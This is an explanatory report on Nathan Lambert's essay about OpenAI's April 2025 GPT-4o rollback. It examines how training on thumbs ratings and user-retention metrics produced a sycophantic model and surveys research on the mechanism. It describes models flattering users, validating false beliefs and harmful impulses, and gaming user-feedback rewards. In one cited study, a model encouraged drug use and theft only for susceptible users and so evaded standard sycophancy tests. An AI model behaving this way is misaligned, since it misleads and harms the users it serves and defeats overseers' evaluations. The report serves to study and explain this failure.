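# Nathan Lambert's "Sycophancy and the art of the model" and the GPT-4o rollback

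## What happened to GPT-4o in April 2025, and what does Lambert's essay say about it?

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It flattered users and encouraged bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. On 4 May, Nathan Lambert, who trains language models himself, published *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) in his newsletter, Interconnects. In it, he traces how a leading laboratory came to release such a model and argues that the underlying problem will last.

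### The April update and its withdrawal

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described an exchange posted on Reddit as his favourite example of the model's sycophancy. A user had proposed a business that would sell, literally, "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and added, "It's not just smart — it's genius." It credited the user with having thought through production, safety, marketing and positioning, singled out a product named "Personalized Piles" for praise, and, by the user's account, recommended putting $30,000 into the venture.

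People share such replies because they are funny, so these examples can't show how often the April update behaved this way. In its full post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company's concerns included mental health and emotional over-reliance.

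The episode ran as follows:

- On Thursday 24 April OpenAI began sending the April update to users, and it finished on Friday 25 April.
- Over the weekend staff watched early usage and feedback. By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted, and late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation.
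- On Monday 28 April OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable while it switched.
- On 29 April came a short public statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's audience in the same statement as 500 million people a week.
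- On 2 May the company published the post-mortem, and Lambert's essay followed two days later.

Lambert says the episode lasted about 3.5 days, which fits a count from the end of the rollout on Friday to somewhere in the middle of the rollback. It lasted closer to five days if counted from the first users on Thursday to the last ones on Tuesday.

OpenAI had expected a subtle change, so it made no announcement, and it later admitted that its release notes held too little information. Outsiders had to infer what had changed from the model's behaviour, and some early guesses blamed the system prompt, which had contained the line "Try to match the user's vibe". Willison chose to believe that OpenAI had fixed the problem partly by deleting that line, but noted that the company had not confirmed it. The prompt was at most part of the cause. Lambert stresses that the April update was a new set of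 model weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A developer can rewrite a prompt in an evening, and OpenAI credited its Sunday-night prompt edit with removing much of the harm, but behaviour learned in the weights stays there until someone replaces or retrains the model.

### How a lab makes an assistant

The neural network behind ChatGPT first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from an enormous body of writing. This phase, called pre-training, gives it a great deal of knowledge but no settled way of answering a question. Post-training then turns it into an assistant with set behaviour.

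Post-training at OpenAI starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This stage uses only the scores, not correct answers, so if the scores favour something their designers didn't want, the model will learn that too.

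A program can score a sum or a piece of code, but it can't check whether a reply was tactful or useful. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the records of their choices are called preference data. A separate network, the reward model, learns from this data to predict what people would choose, and its predictions serve as a reward signal. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, gives InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, as the canonical example. OpenAI fine-tuned it on demonstrations, trained a reward model on comparisons, and then applied reinforcement learning using that reward model.

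The standard mathematics is short. As Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the usual reward model derives from the Bradley–Terry model of preference. It gives each response a number r, and the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. So r measures what people picked, whatever their reasons. If the people who compared responses favoured compliments, compliments raise r. For this reason Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference data as a "proxy signal",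 a stand-in for values that nobody can write down exactly. Over-optimisation occurs when training pushes a model so hard towards a proxy that the score keeps rising while the quality it stood for falls.

By 2025 OpenAI was combining many reward signals. It says it tries to measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the resulting model. For the April update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to single responses, and Lambert puts much of the blame on that addition. The update also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations) and included fresher training data.

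OpenAI checks a candidate model in several ways before release. Offline evaluations test it on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations mostly check for harm that a malicious user could do with it, but also test its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In expert testing, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Finally, in an A/B test, a small share of users get the new version, and the company compares their behaviour with that of everyone else.

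OpenAI's release checks in April 2025 did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. The A/B test was also poorly suited to detecting it, because thumbs ratings were one of its measures, and a model that had learned to get thumbs-up clicks would do well on that measure.

### Lambert's position

When the essay appeared, Lambert was doing the same kind of work he was writing about. He led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit institute in Seattle, where he worked on the Olmo family of open language models. As he tells it in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he arrived at Berkeley in 2017 to study microscopic machines, decided at once that he should be doing AI, and had to talk his way into the field. In 2022 he joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. After ChatGPT came out, he wrote a blog post on RLHF that went viral, and Hugging Face had him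 form a team because of it. He moved to Ai2 in October 2023.

Two of his projects at Ai2 bear on the essay. RewardBench, which he describes as the first evaluation for reward models, tests the component he suspects failed in the April update. Tülu 3, a large post-training project from 2024, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on tasks whose answers a program can check. He was also already writing his textbook publicly on a website he started in 2024. The print edition came out in the summer of 2026, as he announced in Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*. He also left Ai2 in 2026 and is now Executive Director of Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open research on frontier AI, according to Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*. On the same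 page, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who once led ChatGPT, calls Interconnects the best blog on RLHF.

For the April update, Lambert relies on a close reading of OpenAI's post-mortem because he had no access to the company's training runs. When he goes beyond the post-mortem, he usually signals it with "likely" or "it seems as if". His other evidence comes from conversations with unnamed people who train model behaviour at several laboratories. His account of what OpenAI did is therefore only as reliable as OpenAI's own, and his expertise counts for more when he explains why such a procedure would go wrong.

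### The essay's argument

Lambert states his thesis in the first sentence, that the episode is "far from just being a training methodology problem". He accepts that the training went wrong, but argues that the failure also reflects what chatbots are becoming. ChatGPT now competes with products people use for company and entertainment, such as Character AI, CHAI and Meta AI, much as Netflix competes with YouTube and TikTok. Heavy use costs OpenAI money, but it is also the company's biggest advantage over rivals, so OpenAI has to protect it. The company has also been giving ChatGPT more personality and a memory for its users. Lambert sees this as a move towards models tuned to individuals, which are extremely hard to test because testers would have to invent personas covering every normal kind of user.

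Lambert concludes from this that preference tuning is "one of the unsolvable problems facing chatbots". By the spring of 2025, most attention had gone to reasoning models, which learn from problems with checkable answers. Lambert expects progress from that kind of training to level off eventually, but he thinks RLHF "will never fully be solved", because it requires taste and questions of taste have no final answer. The phrase "the art of the model" in his title refers to this need for taste.

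Lambert gives less support for the commercial half of his thesis than for the technical half. His comparison with Netflix is an analogy, and he offers no evidence that competition for users' time shaped this update. He also reports that the people who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories do not have user retention "remotely on their radar". Competition could still affect a model without anyone at the company intending it, if the pressure reaches the model through what users click on, but Lambert does not make that connection himself.

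Lambert addresses five questions in the body of the essay, including what happened in the release process. He says OpenAI had no measurement that would show the model was strange. Expert testers sensed a problem, but the numbers looked good and the company relied on them, as he thinks habit has trained researchers to do.

To explain GPT-4o's sycophancy, Lambert points to the signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which he thinks was too easy to over-optimise. In his view, OpenAI had also made its training more complicated faster than it had built the tests to match.

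Lambert praises OpenAI for responding quickly and openly. He predicts that people will cite its post-mortem as one of the best public descriptions of how a laboratory decides on a release, and he credits the company for already having an instruction against sycophancy in its Model Spec. He criticizes OpenAI for getting "too deep in the data" and for being slow to grasp that a company with so many users is no longer just a research laboratory and must treat any change to its model as serious. He cites Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's remark that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right.

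Turning last to what comes next, Lambert calls the flattery a training and evaluation error. He rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flatter people on purpose and retreated only when they complained, and is surprised that many respected people in his circles believe it. He thinks the deeper problem is that OpenAI and its competitors each tune a single default model for a huge variety of people and uses, while many of their own staff work with clever prompts or special versions and lose sight of what the average user gets. The free text breaks off shortly afterwards, at the words "In the future, models will:", and the rest of the essay is for paying subscribers.

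## Why would training on thumbs ratings make a model flatter its users?

In an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that its changes to user feedback, memory and training data had each looked beneficial separately, but that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once combined. It gave the thumbs signal as one example and never blamed it alone. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

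Lambert thinks OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This is a reasonable guess, because in reinforcement learning the model writes new responses that no user has seen, so something has to predict the rating. OpenAI has not confirmed it. Its post-mortem leaves out the weight of the thumbs signal, the make-up of the primary signal, and any comparison with a model trained without thumbs ratings. The New York Times later reported that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The missing comparison would be the most direct test of Lambert's explanation for the flattery. Without it, the case rests on how such signals work in general and on experiments elsewhere.

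### Turning clicks into a reward

The standard reward model learns from pairs, and only the gap between the two scores matters. A thumbs rating usually concerns a single response, so there is no second score to subtract. The usual solution is to give the response a score s and put that score alone through the same formula, treating p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) as the probability of a thumbs-up. With t = 1 for a thumbs-up and t = 0 for a thumbs-down, training minimises the binary cross-entropy:

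loss = −[t · log p + (1 − t) · log(1 − p)]

If the model predicts a thumbs-up with probability p = 0.9, its loss is about 0.11 when the user clicks thumbs-up and about 2.30 when the user clicks thumbs-down. Over many clicks, the average loss is lowest when p matches the share of thumbs-up among rated responses of that kind.

That share covers only the people who click. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 1,000 users get a flattering reply, and 40 click thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. Another 1,000 get a candid reply, and 10 click each way. The model learns to score flattery at 80% and candour at 50%, although more than nine in ten users in each group didn't click. The users who praised the flattering reply never saw the candid one, so the data can't show which they would have chosen.

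Lambert suspects that the people who rate responses are part of the problem. He understands why frustrated people click thumbs-down, but he has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up, and he isn't surprised that thumbs-up ratings go along with engagement bait. He offers no data for this.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They wanted to find conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a separate sample of Claude conversations, sycophantic validation was the most common way of distorting beliefs. Flagged conversations in all three categories received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The share was also above average where users had visibly adopted a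 false belief. It was well below average where users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements, and those conversations often contained signs of regret. Thumbs ratings therefore seem to reflect harm that users have noticed, but not false beliefs that they are pleased with.

The ratings covered whole conversations, and there is no record of how the same users would have rated a different answer, but the contrast with an ordinary reward model is still informative. The researchers wrote 360 prompts to invite the harmful kind of answer, sampled up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one that a standard preference model scored highest. This did not make that kind of answer much more or less common. The preference for it appears to be stronger in raw thumbs ratings than in a reward model built the usual way, as Lambert's explanation requires.

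### A small change in weight can tip the model

The following example is invented. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. Training combines two signals, with weight w on thumbs and 1 − w on the primary signal:

total = (1 − w) × primary + w × thumbs

| | Primary | Thumbs | Total at w = 0.3 | Total at w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
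| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The candid reply has the higher total when w is 0.3, and the flattering one does when w is 0.4. The totals are equal when 0.8 − 0.5w = 0.5 + 0.4w, which gives w = 1/3. Above that weight, the primary signal still scores the candid reply higher by the same margin as before, but it no longer decides the outcome. An added signal can therefore weaken the primary signal's influence without any change to the primary signal itself.

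A higher total doesn't mean that the model always gives that reply. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number β sets its strength. In the ideal solution to this trade-off,

trained odds = starting odds × exp(reward gap / β).

If β = 0.05 and the model starts out giving each reply half the time, then at w = 0.3 the flattering reply scores 0.03 lower than the other, so its odds become exp(−0.6), or about 0.55 to 1, and its share falls to about 35%. At w = 0.4 it scores 0.06 higher, so its odds become exp(1.2), or about 3.3 to 1, and its share rises to about 77%.

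The second case is also a small example of over-optimisation. Training raises the average total from 0.63 to about 0.65, so the run looks like a success, but the average primary score drops from 0.65 to about 0.57. Loosening the penalty to β = 0.02 would raise flattery to about 95%. The result also depends on how often the model flattered before training. At β = 0.05, a model that began by flattering 1% of the time would reach only about 3%.

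### Does training always chase the simplest reward?

Lambert writes that with multiple rewards, reinforcement learning "will always hillclimb on the simplest one". Praise is surely simpler to produce than good judgement, yet at w = 0.3 the model in the example moves away from praise. This is because training increases the total reward, and nothing in the formula measures simplicity.

The tendency he describes is real, however. Training can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and many current methods compare a group of responses to one prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every response in the group fails equally on a hard measure, the easy measure alone determines which ones are reinforced. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which studies combinations of objectives such as correct mathematics and short answers, reports that when one objective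 is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of how the objectives are weighted.

They also describe a remedy, which is to grant the easy reward only when a response reaches a set threshold on the hard one. They found that this protected the important objective better than giving it more weight. In the invented example, if the thumbs score counts only when the primary score is at least 0.7, the flattering reply's total at w = 0.4 drops from 0.66 to 0.30, and the candid reply scores clearly higher.

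*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) calls the reversal in the example "advantage priority inversion". An advantage is roughly how far a response scores above or below the expected score. When two signals disagree, the secondary one prevails if its weighted advantage is larger than the primary one's. Lowering the secondary signal's weight makes this rarer but can't rule it out, because the sizes of the advantages vary from response to response. The paper's method lets a conflicting secondary signal shrink the primary advantage towards zero but never reverse it.

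So "always" is too strong. Lambert's line is a fair warning about adding rewards together when one is much easier to earn, but designers can prevent the problem. Neither group tested flattery, and OpenAI has not said whether it had such a safeguard. Knowing OpenAI's reward weights alone wouldn't settle much either, because their effect depends on how the signals are scaled. If training first rescales both signals to the same spread, as Liu and colleagues do, the switch in the example happens at a weight of one half instead of one third.

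### Experiments with user reactions

The closest live experiment took place at Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a response from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a Love reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. About one message in a thousand gets one. They trained the model with binary cross-entropy on a million examples and counted a message without a heart as a 0. Unlike a model trained only on thumbs clicks, it therefore also learned from users who didn't react.

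They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

- At a weight of 0.1, Love reactions rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by about 4%.
- At a weight of 0.3, Love reactions rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by about 16%. In absolute terms, hearts went from 0.100% of messages to 0.128%.

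The responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model also learned to say "bye" more often, because messages containing the word were twice as likely as average to get a heart in the training data. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Han and colleagues suggest fixing this by counting the heart score only when helpfulness is high. A similar condition worked for Liu and colleagues.

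This experiment supports Lambert on over-optimisation and shows that a modest weight on user reactions can change a model's manner. It also counts against "always", since the trade-off changed with the weight. But the researchers measured tone, not sycophancy. Their closest evidence on sycophancy was that their reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so it would be unlikely to mark down a pleasing falsehood.

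Meta chose hearts partly because, among new users, a larger share of hearts on the first day was associated with a higher chance of still being active in the second week. The association was stronger than for thumbs-up. This is relevant to Lambert's commercial argument because Meta's interest in keeping users influenced the model through what they clicked.

Sycophancy itself appears in an earlier experiment with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-style feedback from another language model. Some of the simulated users approved of answers that supported a harmful wish or an extreme political opinion. Within a few rounds, the trained model was encouraging drug use and theft, and agreeing with whatever political views the user expressed. In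 the therapy conversations, it learned to give harmful encouragement even when only 2% of users rewarded it. The model recognised those users from what they had said about themselves, and treated the others properly. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little change.

The researchers built the weakness into their simulated users, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward such answers. It does show what training can do when some users reward them, and the ratings of Claude suggest that some real people do.

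### Does the problem begin with who rates the answers?

Ordinary preference data also records what people like, so it could be biased in the same way. Lambert refers to a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) summarises that paper as finding that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

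Shapira and colleagues work out when training on such preferences makes a model more sycophantic than it was. Take a prompt that states a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Under light training, sycophancy rises if the endorsing responses earn a higher reward on average. Under heavier training the comparison is between averages of exp(r/β), where r is the reward, so a few endorsing responses with very high scores can tip the result. (They write β the other way up, as a multiplier of the reward.)

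Raters can usually favour agreement without the reward model learning to favour it, because a standard reward model responds to the strength of preferences as well as their direction. Suppose raters choose the response that agrees with the user 60% of the time in nine comparisons, but only 1% of the time in a tenth. The average log-odds across the ten comparisons favour the response that corrects the user.

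To see how common the tilt is, the researchers took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a user's objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then sampled several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one. As they sampled more, sycophancy rose on the prompts with this tilt and fell on the rest. These reward models therefore held sycophancy in check on most prompts, as OpenAI says its primary signal had done, but optimizing harder for their scores made it worse on a large minority.

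In Lambert's essay, John Schulman conjectures that sycophancy probably results from having the "same person doing the prompting and labeling", especially when that person is the user. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture, which they did not test. They suggest that someone with a mistaken belief may write it into the prompt and then prefer the answer that agrees, while an independent rater may not share the mistake. Thumbs ratings are an extreme case, because the rater is normally the user who asked the question.

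*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit of preference data, found mixed results. The study, done at Meta, sampled three public datasets and used a language model to grade 41,783 examples in which a user made a claim. The model judged whether the claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. Its judgments matched those of the majority of human judges on 92% of a test set. The "agreeability gap" is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

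| Dataset | Who judged, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe it | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the requests | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users on an open platform | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

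Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and much of the preferred agreement was with claims that deserved it. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to between 0.1 and 2.3 points. This weakens the claim that people generally teach models to flatter. Three of the researchers also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the best result.

The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims fits Schulman's conjecture, if its voters were judging answers to their own questions. But HH-RLHF has the largest gap overall, and the datasets also differ in their subjects, their raters and the instructions those raters received. A proper test would use the same prompts and compare ratings from the people who wrote them with ratings from others, which the study does not do. The study is even weaker evidence about thumbs ratings, since all its raters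 chose between responses rather than rating one alone. The researchers also did not train a model on the preferences.

LMArena, whose "backlash" Lambert mentions in his subtitle, was formerly called Chatbot Arena and ranks models by users' votes. Shortly before his essay appeared, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper led by Cohere Labs, examined how companies could exploit the site's lack of transparency to raise their scores. LMArena disputed parts of the paper, which Lambert only lists as background. As with GPT-4o, a developer who tunes a model to win votes is optimising for users' immediate approval. Judging by the +23.4 points, that approval appears to go to the wrong answer sometimes.

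### Agreement from other sources

Thumbs ratings were one of several changes in the April update, and sycophancy can also arise without any human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring instructions for 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on scores from an automated judge, once with each value emphasised and once with its opposite. Emphasising the value produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement on average after 1,000 training steps, up from 0.34 points after ten. They had chosen these values because they expected them to cause problems. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

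Memory bears more directly on the April episode, because OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished models on 3,298 questions designed to tempt them into agreeing, with and without a paragraph about the user placed directly before the question. A profile that fitted the user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, while someone else's profile changed little. All 14 models got worse, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). GPT-4o's rate of inappropriate agreement rose from about 28% to 46%, but OpenAI had withdrawn the April update long before this test.

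The test used synthetic users, whose profiles are tidier than those of real people, so the researchers expect a smaller effect in ordinary use. The result is still a concern for models tailored to each user, because none of the 14 models needed new training to become more agreeable.

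## Did OpenAI release the flattering model by mistake?

OpenAI had several chances to notice that its April update flattered users before releasing it. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, its offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, "generally looked good", and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The safety evaluations didn't test for flattery, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, not to stop a launch.

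Only the expert testers had doubts about the model. Some said its behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were more concerned about its new tone and style. OpenAI writes that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

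OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few people had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update because test users had reacted well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

Lambert finds OpenAI's decision to release the model easy to understand. He estimates that a release like this involves perhaps hundreds of signals. Researchers habitually trust numbers, and with so many they can easily believe they have measured everything. Hunches about models are harder to trust because odd models are common and testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. Lambert is a little impressed that such failures don't happen more often.

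In the remark he quotes, Bezos adds that the usual fault is "that you're not measuring the right thing", rather than bad data collection. This fits the April update. The A/B test may have counted clicks and visits accurately, but it measured whether people liked the model, while the testers were judging whether it behaved well. The remark is less helpful as a rule for releases, because OpenAI has not said how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out fine. Ignoring the testers was reckless if such false alarms are rare, but if they happen with most updates, one more vague complaint gave the company little information.

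### Lambert's case against malice

Lambert gives two reasons for calling the release an error. He thinks OpenAI's culture favours useful output over "engagement farming", even if the business earns less than it could from advertising. He also reports that the people who train model behaviour aren't thinking about user retention and have more immediate problems, such as making a model suitably permissive on sensitive topics.

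The second reason covers only one group of staff. A company can release a flattering model that this group never wanted if other people make the decision. OpenAI's description of its A/B tests also counts against Lambert. The tests look at "usage patterns" as well as ratings, so before the release OpenAI considered how people used the new model.

### What employees told the New York Times

The most detailed inside account is a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the newspaper that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the product, which was controversial at the time. By April 2025, the rate at which users came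 back each day or week had become an important measure.

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. A version called HH stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had tried it after the tests and said that it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

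OpenAI's post-mortem said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. These statements could both be true if the team talked about sycophancy and the formal review recorded only a general unease. But the testers' objection was more specific than "slightly off" suggests. If it reached the people who made the decision, they had less excuse for treating it as a matter of taste.

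The rollback also complicates Lambert's account. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and the post-mortem describes its responses as "more balanced". But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune that the "last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. They report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because that would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company was working on fixes, but in the meantime it knowingly gave users a model that its chief executive considered too flattering.

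In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that its newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This weakens Lambert's argument from culture, though it doesn't show what anyone intended in April. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company watches whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is a fair reason to track the figure, but people may also come back because a model flatters them, and the figure alone doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

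### Choosing flattery without wanting it

A company can therefore end up with a flattering model by choosing the version that people return to most. In another invented example, five versions of a model vary in usefulness and flattery. The two traits are independent, normally distributed with the same spread, and raise the return rate equally. The company never looks at flattery and keeps the version with the highest return rate.

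The best of five random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The combined score has √2 times the spread of either trait, and each trait accounts for half of the winner's lead:

1.16 × √2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.82

The winning version is on average about 0.8 standard deviations more useful than a typical candidate and about 0.8 standard deviations more flattering. Nobody at this company wants flattery, and the decision looks sound because the model is more useful. But the company would tend to get a more flattering model whenever it chose this way, so the flattery isn't just bad luck.

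The example assumes that flattery brings people back. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) tested a version of this assumption in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns, and the model either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the other two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply.

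Participants rated the sycophantic responses 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and rated their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions about 13% higher, or 0.61 points on a seven-point scale in the live chats. After those chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

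The researchers asked people what they intended to do and did not track whether they came back. They also had no neutral model for comparison, because participants often read neutral responses as approval, so part of the 13% may reflect a dislike of criticism. The Times's four sources did describe real users returning to HH more often, but the newspaper gives no figures. Together, the two accounts make it likely that flattery raised OpenAI's return rate.

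In one of the experiments, the researchers gave some participants warm, human-like replies and others neutral, machine-like ones. The style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed tone and style, so a model that dropped the gushing but still took the user's side might go unnoticed by such testers and distort people's judgement just as much.

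Cheng and colleagues also measured 11 models from seven developers, including GPT-4o. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. A scheme at OpenAI wouldn't explain such a widespread fault well, and this favours Lambert's view. But the cause could still be commercial, because all these developers want people to use their models. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will fix the problem.

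### Did anyone see it coming?

Lambert calls the release a "simple" error, but some employees had warned about the risk. The Wall Street Journal reported this in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. The article attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

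Early versions that relied heavily on this training improved little on tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected with voters on LMArena. One person who worked on the model described the resulting rise in daily users as "a 'wow' bump". Engineers kept using these signals in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI had also recently told its models not to be sycophantic, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI could therefore have prevented the error with knowledge it already had, though none of this shows that it wanted a flattering model.

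### Schneider's challenge

The journalist Jordan Schneider pressed Lambert on intent in ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War*, an interview about the essay. Schneider agreed that the flattery "clearly wasn't intentional, at least not on that day", but he doubted that OpenAI's culture would last. The company was bringing in a senior executive who had run Instacart and, before that, had helped build Facebook's systems for testing and increasing engagement. Schneider argued that engineers lose control of a technology as more money depends on it. Even if OpenAI didn't use such methods to increase engagement, he expected others to.

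Lambert conceded much of the point in reply. He separated the people who shape a model's behaviour from the leaders who follow its metrics, and said most people would agree that Altman is "hypergrowth-focused". But Altman doesn't edit training data. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour, could remove a stock phrase such as "as a language model" from the data if she didn't want the model to use it. Reinforcement learning makes such precise control harder, so a model can end up with a fault that the staff didn't want.

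Lambert also said that researchers may not realise how far leaders can steer them by setting a strong narrative. He didn't know who makes the final choice between versions of a model, or by what criteria. He said that people should examine whether the episode was "somewhat intentional", a possibility he was less open to in his essay.

The Times investigation later described much the same division, with the company following its metrics over the objection of the team in charge of behaviour. Lambert may well be right about the people he spoke to, but their priorities don't explain the release. Although no published evidence shows that OpenAI set out to build a flattering model, there is good evidence that it favoured a version partly because people came back to it, despite the behaviour team's objection.

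### OpenAI's promises and its later record

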